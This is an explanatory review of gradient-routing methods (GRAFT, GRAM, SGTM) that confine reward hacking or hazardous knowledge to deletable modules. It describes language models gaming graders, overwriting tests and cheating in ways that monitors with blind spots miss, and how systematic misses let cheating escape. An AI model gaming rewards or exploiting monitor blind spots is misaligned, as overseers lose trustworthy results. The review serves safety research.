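Without this effect, there would be little reason to use gradient routing against unwanted behaviour. A developer with perfect labels could delete every bad example from a fixed dataset, or penalise every cheat in reinforcement learning, and no form of cheating would escape. (GRAM has a separate use, because it produces several versions of a model from one training run.)

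Shilov and colleagues tested this on models trained on English and Spanish stories. They varied the share of Spanish stories labelled as Spanish and the share of English stories mislabelled as Spanish. Filtering removed as much Spanish as SGTM, their routing method, only when every Spanish story was labelled. SGTM's advantage was especially large when 40% to 80% of the Spanish stories were labelled. But the filtered models were usually better at English, so filtering would have been the better choice with perfect labels.

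Accurate labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier, built by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025, that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A developer who used it as a filter would discard over 8% of the training data, most of it harmless.

### Three possible explanations

In GRAFT, when the monitor misses an attempt, that attempt updates both modules at full weight. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons the kept module might still learn little from missed attempts. The model may make fewer of them, each may cause a smaller update, or the discarded module may take a larger share of the update.

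They call the first of these effects preempting exploration. If the model already earns high rewards by cheating in a way the monitor catches, it gains little by finding another way to cheat. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the pressure to do something more often is

p(r − V),

where p is how often the model does it, r is the reward it earns and V is the model's average reward. Suppose honest attempts earn 0.6 on average and any cheat earns 1. For an honest model, r − V is 0.4 for an undetected cheat. Once the model uses detectable cheats in 90% of its attempts, V rises to 0.96 and r − V falls to 0.04, a tenth of what it was. Undetected cheats should then stay rare, and the kept module should see few of them.

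This explanation fits Countdown-Code, where the two forms of cheating that the monitor missed never became common. It can't explain the results in toy environments where the full model kept cheating in undetected ways throughout training but the kept module learned little of it. It also can't apply to supervised finetuning, where the examples are fixed in advance.

Inoculation would make each update smaller. If what the discarded module has learned from flagged cheats also makes unflagged cheats likely, little error remains for the kept module to correct. If this were the whole explanation, a module trained in advance on the labelled examples and then frozen should work about as well as GRAFT, but it did worse in Ward and colleagues' supervised experiment.

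Absorption would change how the modules divide each update. If the discarded module already has features for cheating, an unlabelled cheat may strengthen those features, so training puts less pressure on the kept module to develop its own. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the term "absorption", used it more broadly to include the specialised features reducing prediction error on related unlabelled examples. Ward and colleagues would count that effect as inoculation.

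A small calculation shows how inoculation and absorption differ. Suppose each module has one hidden unit, which takes the value a_K in the kept module and a_D in the discarded one whenever the model sees a certain kind of unlabelled cheat. Training adjusts only the weight on each unit's output. Let e be the error before training on these examples. Each gradient step changes the two modules' contributions in the ratio a_K² to a_D², so by the time the error has disappeared, the kept module has contributed

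e × a_K² / (a_K² + a_D²).

| Case | Starting error e | a_K | a_D | Learned by the kept module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inoculation only | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Absorption only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.02 |

Inoculation alone and absorption alone leave the same amount of cheating in the kept module, so you can't distinguish them by a low cheating rate after the deletion, but you can by their gradients. The gradient for each output weight is proportional to the value of its hidden unit. With inoculation alone, both modules get equally small gradients, whereas with absorption alone, the discarded module's gradient is three times as large as the kept module's.

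### Half the labels missing in pretraining

Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data for models with 400 million parameters, using the same four restricted subjects as before. Data filtering and FT-LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, so their main networks learned from whatever virology or cybersecurity it contained. GRAM switched on and updated the main network and all four modules for every unlabelled batch.

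With every module switched off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, while filtering and FT-LoRA both scored 0.85. A score of 0.60 means the model predicted those subjects as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. The scores varied little across three training runs. GRAM also did slightly worse on general text (0.96, against 0.99 for the other two), but that difference is much too small to explain the gap on restricted subjects.

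The result is more surprising because about half of the *labelled* restricted batches also updated GRAM's main network. The main network therefore trained on more restricted text than the filtered model did, yet was worse at predicting it. This seems to be because a specialised module was active whenever the main network learned from that text.

Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but acknowledge they haven't tested this directly. Inoculation would produce the same outcome, since an active virology module would leave less error for the main network to correct. Some of the gap may also come from disruption rather than missing knowledge, because the main network never processed restricted text with all the modules off during training. Finetuning the models on a small sample of that text, as in the tests of recovery, would help separate these explanations.

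Roland and colleagues also changed GRAM's design for this test, shrinking each module from about 10% of the width of the baseline's MLP to 1.25%, and the main MLP to 95%. They found changes of this kind necessary for good performance, so a developer with incomplete labels might also need to tune the design.

### Spanish stories without labels

SGTM reserves a small part of an ordinary network for the unwanted material and deletes that part after training. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, training on unlabelled Spanish stories updated the whole network.

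The filtered models quickly became better at Spanish as the share of unlabelled Spanish stories grew, even when that share was small. The models trained with SGTM improved more slowly, and were worse at Spanish than the filtered models at every nonzero rate of missing labels. Shilov and colleagues checked whether this was only because SGTM produces a weaker model. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, SGTM still had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at the same English loss.

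They also measured how much Spanish reached the part of the network that remains after the deletion. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found how much Spanish gave the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model. The leakage is then

leakage = (Spanish tokens the ordinary model needed) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens SGTM trained on).

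In one run, 20% of the Spanish tokens, or 144 million, were unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from everything the filter misses.

In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues find this trend encouraging because filtering may become less effective as models grow. They cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. However, attackers design such examples to have a large effect, so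 ordinary text that a filter misses may matter less.

Shilov and colleagues usually corrected their losses for the very low word probabilities that a deletion can cause. They didn't do so here, so the leakage figures may be somewhat too low. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, and labels were missing at random, so the labelled stories were representative of the unlabelled ones.

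The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic in this respect, because its labels missed the biology in articles on neighbouring subjects such as medicine. After the deletion, the SGTM model was about as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the compute. The two filtered models were about as good as one trained with 4% to 5%, including the model whose strict filter discarded all the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. On those neighbouring subjects, SGTM matched an unfiltered model trained with 62% of the compute, compared with 33% for the strict filter. SGTM had evidently learned other things from the neighbouring articles but very little of their biology. Shilov and colleagues found much the same differences between SGTM and filtering when they repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare.

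### Looking for absorption in the gradients

Shilov and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of absorption. They took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels and computed gradients on new English and Spanish stories, this time without blocking any of them. For each story, they measured

|∇θ| / |θ|,

the size of the gradient for one part of the network relative to the size of that part's parameters.

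Spanish stories produced large relative gradients mainly in the reserved part, and English stories mainly in the rest of the network. The reserved part also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English. Absorption predicts this pattern, and the training rule was not forcing it at that point.

The evidence is weaker for the rest of the network, which is the part that stays. Its gradients were only slightly smaller for Spanish stories than for English ones. If only the size of the gradients mattered, it should have learned a good deal of Spanish from unlabelled stories, but the leakage was tiny. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too. They took these measurements from a model that had finished training with perfect labels, so the results can't show how quickly the specialisation develops, or whether it develops as clearly when many labels are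 missing.

Ward and colleagues did not find the same pattern with GRAFT. In exploratory experiments in their toy environments, for which they give no figures, the gradients did not separate strongly by module. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak. The difference could arise because SGTM trains from scratch, which allows the reserved part to become the main place where the network represents Spanish. GRAFT's two modules read from a frozen base that already has features relevant to cheating, so both can use those features from the start.

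### Copying an agent that cheats

Ward and colleagues' largest experiment used supervised finetuning, where preempting exploration can't contribute to the result. The examples came from Terminal Wrench, a dataset that Bercovich and colleagues published in 2026. It contains 331 command-line tasks whose grading can be exploited, and multi-turn records of leading language models attempting them. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the records for 232 tasks and kept the other 99 for testing.

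Half of the training records showed cheating. The models that produced these records had been prompted to look for weaknesses in the grading, and Ward and colleagues removed that prompt before training. They then labelled a random 20% of the cheating records. The rest made up about 44% of the unlabelled data.

They compared GRAFT with several alternatives:

- *Perfect filtering* removed all the cheating records, labelled or not.
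- *Monitor filtering* removed only the labelled ones.
- *An inoculation adapter* learned from the labelled records alone. They froze it and then trained the kept module on the unlabelled records.
- *Two modules without routing* both learned from everything, and they deleted one of the two at the end.
- *Gradient ascent* trained the model away from the labelled records.

They also tested inoculation prompting, ordinary finetuning on all the records, and Qwen3-32B without further training. The model had up to 64 turns for each task. A second language model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged whether it had cheated. A solution counted as correct only if it passed the task's grading and the judge did not flag it.

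The results were clearest when the models were tested with the original prompt, which asked for cheating. The GRAFT model cheated on none of the 99 tasks. The untrained model and the perfectly filtered one each cheated on about 30%, and the model with two unrouted modules cheated on about 80%. GRAFT also solved about as many tasks correctly as perfect filtering. Ward and colleagues read its attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly.

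To reach a rate of zero, the kept module must have learned something that works against the prompt. Capturing all the cheating in the discarded module would probably not have been enough, because the kept module would then have learned only from honest behaviour, like the perfectly filtered model, which still cheated on 30% of tasks when asked. The kept module may have learned, as in Countdown-Code, to counteract a discarded module that cheated too much because of its double weight on labelled cheats.

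This kind of resistance may not be desirable. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't cheat when told to is failing to follow the user's instructions. In this experiment, they told the model that it was an authorised tester working in a sandbox and asked it to report if it found no weakness. A company checking its own grading software might send a similar request and would want the model to comply. Ward and colleagues present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can effectively reduce a tendency.

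Without the prompt, the results are much less clear. GRAFT's cheating rate was among the lowest, but every method except ordinary finetuning and monitor filtering stayed below roughly 5%. One of those methods, training two modules without routing and deleting one, solved more tasks than GRAFT, so a developer who tested only under normal conditions would have had no reason to prefer GRAFT to it.

GRAFT outperformed the inoculation adapter, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that inoculation by a fixed module isn't the whole explanation. But the result doesn't establish absorption. The inoculation adapter was trained only on the labelled records, a tenth of the training data, while GRAFT's discarded module also kept learning from unlabelled cheats. The discarded module may have become better at predicting cheating, and therefore better at inoculating the kept module, without taking a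 larger share of any update.

These results come from one training run per method. The GRAFT model did not cheat on any of 99 tasks, so its true cheating rate is probably below about 3%, but another run might turn out differently. The labelled cheats were also a random sample, so the discarded module was trained on roughly the same kinds of cheating with and without labels, whereas real monitors tend to miss particular kinds.

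### Random misses and blind spots

The six toy environments allow a comparison between random and systematic misses. Ward and colleagues kept the monitors' fixed blind spots, which cause systematic misses, and added random ones by making the monitor flag each cheat outside its blind spot with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. At 0.1, every cheat in the blind spot and nine out of ten cheats outside it updated both modules.

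GRAFT led to less cheating than a reward penalty at each of these levels, and often still reduced cheating considerably at 0.1. It also often left the model worse at the task. Protection should weaken somewhat as labels become rarer, because only flagged attempts train the discarded module without also training the kept one, but a fairly small number of flagged attempts often seems to be enough.

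The comparison is a little unfair to penalties when the detection rate is low, because Ward and colleagues fixed the penalty at 2 for these tests. In the task about objects, an answer with three bonus words gains 0.3. If the monitor catches it 10% of the time, a penalty of 2 subtracts only 0.2 on average, so cheating still yields a net gain. The penalty of 10 they used for this task in the main comparison would have subtracted 1 on average.

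GRAFT can fail when a monitor's misses are systematic. In the adding task, the cheating rate was 60% with a reversed blind spot, which made the monitor miss every answer containing "indeed". GRAFT still worked when Ward and colleagues reversed the blind spots in the cities and personas tasks. They suggest this was because these monitors could still catch a substantial fraction of the cheating.

The base model's behaviour before any training is consistent with this. It cheated in 14.7% of its attempts at the adding task, but only about a fifth of that cheating (2.8% of attempts) was of a type the reversed monitor could catch. The share was about two-fifths for cities and two-thirds for personas.

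However, the share at the start can't be the whole explanation. GRAFT still worked in the task about objects, even though the *original* monitor there could catch only about a fifth of the base model's cheating and had a blind spot much like the reversed one in the adding task. The mix of cheating changes during training, so the form that takes over before the discarded module has specialised may matter more. If the model settles on a form that the monitor never flags, nearly all of its attempts update both modules, leaving almost nothing to route.

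Success also depends on whether training on flagged cheats generalises to unflagged ones. Ward and colleagues list poor generalisation as one way GRAFT can fail. The discarded module from Countdown-Code did generalise to a new form of cheating, writing out the expected answers to LeetCode tests. But a developer can't easily check in advance whether this will happen for cheats nobody has identified.

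### Separating the modules without any labels

Absorption might make a monitor unnecessary. If one module starts out with a slight leaning toward cheating, it could absorb more of what the model learns about cheating and become more specialised, without any labels during training. Ward and colleagues mention a 2026 blog post describing an attempt at this in reinforcement learning, with two LoRA modules on Qwen3-4B. The model had to solve programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the tests.

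The researcher first computed a steering vector from pairs of honest and cheating solutions to the same problem. This vector is a direction in the model's activations that should correspond to cheating. The researcher planned to use it instead of a monitor, routing any attempt whose activations pointed far enough in that direction.

At first this seemed to work, and cheating fell to zero after the deletion. But a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the researcher had added ready-made cheating solutions from another source to the training batches, while the honest solutions came from the model itself, so the vectors only had to distinguish the two sources. Once the model generated all the solutions, none of the vectors made without labels could identify cheating accurately enough to be useful.

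The more successful attempt did not use routing. The researcher set the starting values of the two LoRA modules from the difference between cheating and honest solutions, with opposite signs for the two modules, then trained both on all the data. With both active, the model cheated on 52.9% of problems. Resetting the discarded module to its starting values reduced this to 19.5%, a relative drop of about 63%.

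The evidence that the modules separated as intended is weak. When the researcher swapped the signs, so that the module leaning toward cheating was kept, the final model still cheated on only about 22% of problems and solved slightly fewer (15% compared with 17%). If each module had absorbed the behaviour it initially leaned toward, the swap should have made cheating much worse. Each evaluation used only 32 problems, too few for a difference of two or three points to mean much.

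## How much of the wanted skill is lost?

In most of the experiments on GRAFT, the released model did the task better than the base model, but often worse than a model trained with a reward penalty. The released model could lack some of the wanted skill because the kept module is too small to learn it, or because the discarded module learned it instead. Size rarely seems to matter in reinforcement learning. Losing skill to the discarded module is a more serious risk, and may be why the kept module could do almost none of the task in two of the six toy environments when trained without the anchor updates.

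### Can a small module hold a new task?

The inventors of LoRA expected most new tasks to need only a simple change to the model, and their early tests supported this. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on harder tasks in code and mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a much smaller set of questions with answers. They searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table gives the best scores in per cent, on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

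| Training data | Full finetuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 |

When trained on raw text, LoRA fell behind full finetuning, and the gap grew with more data. When trained on questions and answers, it caught up, but for code it needed a high rank. After four passes through the coding questions, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. For mathematics, rank 64 was nearly enough to match full finetuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems in English are closer to what the model saw in pretraining, so a less familiar task may need a larger module.

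They also measured the change that full finetuning on raw code makes to each weight matrix. Its rank was 10 to 100 times higher than the usual rank of a LoRA module. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the task needs a high-rank change, because a lower-rank solution might exist that full finetuning doesn't find.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports more favourable results. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, again searching for the best learning rate each time. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as quickly as full finetuning and reached the same loss. A module that ran out of capacity kept learning, but more slowly.

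This held only with the right settings. LoRA needed about ten times the learning rate of full finetuning, and in some cases large batches hurt it more. LoRA modules on the attention matrices alone also did worse than modules on the MLPs, even with the same number of parameters. This suggests that GRAFT's adapters, which sit beside the MLPs, are well placed.

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full finetuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because a reward carries so little information. An attempt scored only as a success or failure provides about one bit. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 module for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Supervised finetuning provides information with every token, so it can fill a module much sooner.

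The same estimate applies to GRAFT. Training Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles took 200 steps of 1,088 attempts each, which provided at most about 218,000 bits. The kept module has 28.3 million parameters, about 130 for every bit. This crude estimate suggests that the kept module had plenty of room for the skill. It also had plenty of room for cheating, so a developer can't rely on a small module to keep cheating out.

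More recent results for supervised training are mixed. In a 2026 experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues compared LoRA modules with full finetuning of a separate copy of the model for each topic. On the topics that each version was meant to keep, full finetuning scored 1.03 and LoRA 0.93, where 1 is the score of an ordinary model trained on everything. The two methods did about equally well in a second test, which used an 800-million-parameter model and real scientific text. Roland and colleagues warn that this test suited LoRA, because there was little text on each subject and the model was trained on it only briefly.

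A module can also damage skills that the base model already had, because the base runs with the module on. Biderman and colleagues averaged scores on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on raw code, the fully finetuned model scored 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%. After training on raw mathematics, their scores were almost equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, but that at high learning rates it could forget more. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA still substantially lowered performance on the old tasks, and a penalty for moving away from the original model recovered about 4 percentage points.

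### Skill that ends up in the discarded module

In GRAFT, every unflagged attempt in the target environment updates both modules, so honest practice also trains the module that the developer will delete. If the modules were two free matrices, exactly half of the wanted skill would end up in the deleted one. MLP adapters don't have to split the skill evenly, but Ward and colleagues list this leak as a possible reason for GRAFT's weaker task performance.

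A toy calculation shows how anchor updates can bring the skill back. Suppose each module contributes one number, and the task needs a total of 1. Training with both modules on gives each of them ½. The full model is now correct, so no error remains to train the kept module further. An anchor update runs the kept module alone, where its output is ½ too low, and raises it to 1. The total is then 1½, so the next target update lowers each module by ¼.

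| Latest update | Kept module | Discarded module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Anchor | 1 | ½ | 1½ |
| Target | ¾ | ¼ | 1 |
| Anchor | 1 | ¼ | 1¼ |
| Target | ⅞ | ⅛ | 1 |

The discarded module's share halves each time and approaches zero. GRAFT makes both kinds of update in the same step, but the only stable result in this toy case is still that the kept module holds all of the skill. The calculation assumes that the anchor tasks use that skill. LeetCode problems could move general coding ability and the answer format into the kept module, but they would move less of the skill needed for arithmetic puzzles.

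Leaving out the anchor updates had very different effects in different environments. On Countdown-Code, the kept module's task score was 77.8 without them and 79.2 with them, with standard errors of 0.5 and 1.0, so the difference could easily be chance. The base model scored 60.2. Without anchor updates, task performance fell almost to zero in two of the toy environments and below the base model in a third. The kept module still cheated about as rarely there as in ordinary GRAFT, but this means little if the model can't do the task.

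Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make anchor updates essential on Countdown-Code too, because the kept module would stop producing coherent answers by itself. The toy runs lasted 500 to 2,000 steps and the Countdown-Code runs only 200, which fits this explanation. The toy model is also about 60 times smaller, so training length may not be the only cause of the difference.

Roland and colleagues measured a similar effect in GRAM by varying how often a random module was on while the main network trained on general text. In the children's-story model, when no module was on during this training, the main network scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but 0.87 with a module attached. When a module was on for 40% to 80% of the general-text batches, both scores were about 0.93. When one was always on, the main network scored only 0.79 by itself, because it had come to depend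 on modules that the developer might remove.

Stricter separation also reduced the wanted skill in GRAM. When text about a restricted topic never updated the main network, GRAM scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.88 on the topics it was meant to keep. When such text always updated it, those scores rose to 0.97 and 1.04, but the score on the removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. Similarly, the plain version of inoculation adapters strongly suppresses unwanted traits but also weakens the wanted ones.

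### When the model never tries the task

No routing rule can preserve a skill that the model never practises. This happened in the harder version of the sorting task, where the unwanted habit is copying the list without sorting it. Copying earns a reward on only some prompts. In the standard version, the other prompts include an instruction to reply with just the sorted list. The harder version omits this instruction, so the only clue to which prompts reward copying is that the largest number comes first.

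The model didn't use this clue and copied every list, including those where copying earned no bonus. If a model sorts a list in only one attempt out of 1,000, a group of 32 attempts has a 97% chance of containing no sorted list. When all 32 attempts are identical copies, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learned nothing from the prompts that should have taught it to sort.

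GRAFT can't correct this because it doesn't change the reward. A reward penalty did slightly better. Suppose a copy earns 0.8 and a half-correct attempt at sorting earns 0.5. Without a penalty, training favours the copy. If the monitor flags the copy and deducts 2, the copy earns −1.2 and training favours the sorting attempt, so sorting earns more reward than copying on more prompts. The gain was probably small because the monitor misses copies with commas between the numbers, which still earn their full reward. Ward and colleagues note that a monitor good enough to remove all reward for copying would solve the problem.

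Sorting is an extreme case, because the model can't copy a list and sort it in the same answer. In most of the other toy tasks, it can give a correct answer and add the rewarded words. On Countdown-Code, cheating replaces the honest solution, but the model kept practising arithmetic when half the prompts clearly ruled cheating out. A developer who uses GRAFT therefore needs to check that the full model still makes some honest attempts, since the reward can be high even without them.

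### Running several modules together

A developer might want to train several skills in separate modules and switch on whichever ones a user needs. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and data filtering would require a separate training run for each.

Roland and colleagues tested their 800-million-parameter models with only the virology module on and with all four modules on. GRAM was about as good at virology in both cases. FT-LoRA, which trains separate LoRA modules on a frozen base, got worse in every category when all its modules were on and their outputs were added together.

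GRAM's result is surprising because that model had never trained with all four modules on. Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for why its modules combine better. One possibility is that GRAM's main network had some training with a random module attached, while FT-LoRA's base was frozen before any module existed. The children's-story results give this some support, because a main network without such training did worse on general stories with just one module on. But nobody has tested whether this explains why several modules combine better.

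Having more modules did less harm than running them together. Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted story topics from 4 to 20 while keeping total training the same. Scores stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on retained topics. Removal became slightly less effective, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

The GRAFT experiments all use one kept module. If a developer trained coding with one pair of modules and medicine with another, then added both kept modules to the same base, the skills might interfere with each other as they did in FT-LoRA. The modules in GRAFT are MLPs, but this may not reduce the interference, since the form of the module made little difference in Roland and colleagues' other tests.

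### Knowledge with more than one use

Some wanted and unwanted abilities depend on the same knowledge. For example, Roland and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines also helps in developing biological weapons. Deleting a virology module that holds this knowledge makes the model less useful for both, while any of it that stays in the main network remains available for both. They conclude that when abilities overlap this much, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

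The lost knowledge can be quite ordinary. In one example, they took a sentence about how the herpes virus HSV-1 lies dormant in the body and measured how much harder each word was to predict without the virology module. The largest increases were for words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral". The model would need to understand the same words to answer a doctor's question about cold sores. Shilov and colleagues saw the effect on a larger scale: removing biology from their Wikipedia model also made it worse at medicine and chemistry.

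With GRAM, a developer could switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. But a member of the public with a harmless question would get the weaker model, and the laboratory's version could still help someone there build a weapon.

Reward hacking may involve less overlap of this kind, because a developer wants to remove a tendency and keep the knowledge behind it. A model has to read a test to find out what its program should do, and the same ability lets it write out the expected answers. The model can still use that ability legitimately as long as the tendency to misuse it is in the module that gets removed. This may be why GRAFT's models lost most of their cheating and still improved at coding, though no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

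### Practical costs

GRAFT's two modules together add about 1.2% to the parameters of SmolLM2-135M, 0.7% to those of Qwen3-8B and 0.4% to those of Qwen3-32B. Only half of these added parameters are used after the deletion. A developer can also merge the kept module into the base as a slightly wider MLP, so that ordinary software can run the model. GRAM's modules are larger. In the 800-million-parameter model, each is a tenth as wide as the main MLP, so four of them add 40% to the MLP parameters, although a version that keeps one subject runs only one of the four.

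Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, estimates that LoRA takes about 67% of the computation of full finetuning. Less computation doesn't always make training faster, however. Biderman and colleagues found that training with standard LoRA software often took longer than full finetuning at the same batch size.

Routing also makes the training code harder to write. Developers usually split a large batch into pieces and add up the gradients before each update. In GRAM, different pieces may have to update different modules, so adding up all the gradients would send some to the wrong place. In their comparison of model sizes, Roland and colleagues avoided this for GRAM models below 5 billion parameters by putting only one kind of text in each batch. For the largest model and in several other experiments, they used code that could mix several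 kinds and still keep the gradients apart. In one run with 200 million parameters, mixing raised GRAM's score on the subjects it was meant to keep from 0.75 to 1.11. An ordinary model also improved with mixed batches, from 0.76 to 1.00, so routing wasn't the only cause of the lower scores. Still, a developer could lose much of the wanted skill through a seemingly minor choice about how to batch the text.

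The anchor environment may be the hardest requirement, since it has to exercise the same skills as the real task without rewarding cheating. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check thoroughly, hoping that what the kept module learns there carries over to harder ones. They haven't tested how large the difference in difficulty can be.

It is also unknown what happens if training continues after the discarded module is removed, which is where the GRAFT experiments end. Companies usually train a language model in several stages. A later stage that rewards cheating could teach the model to cheat again, and one that updates the whole model could disturb the skill in the kept module. A developer could run GRAFT last, but any further training could have the same effects.

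Neither the GRAFT paper nor the GRAM paper describes a commercial product that uses its method. Roland and colleagues expect that building GRAM into a production system would take significant effort and that leading developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity.
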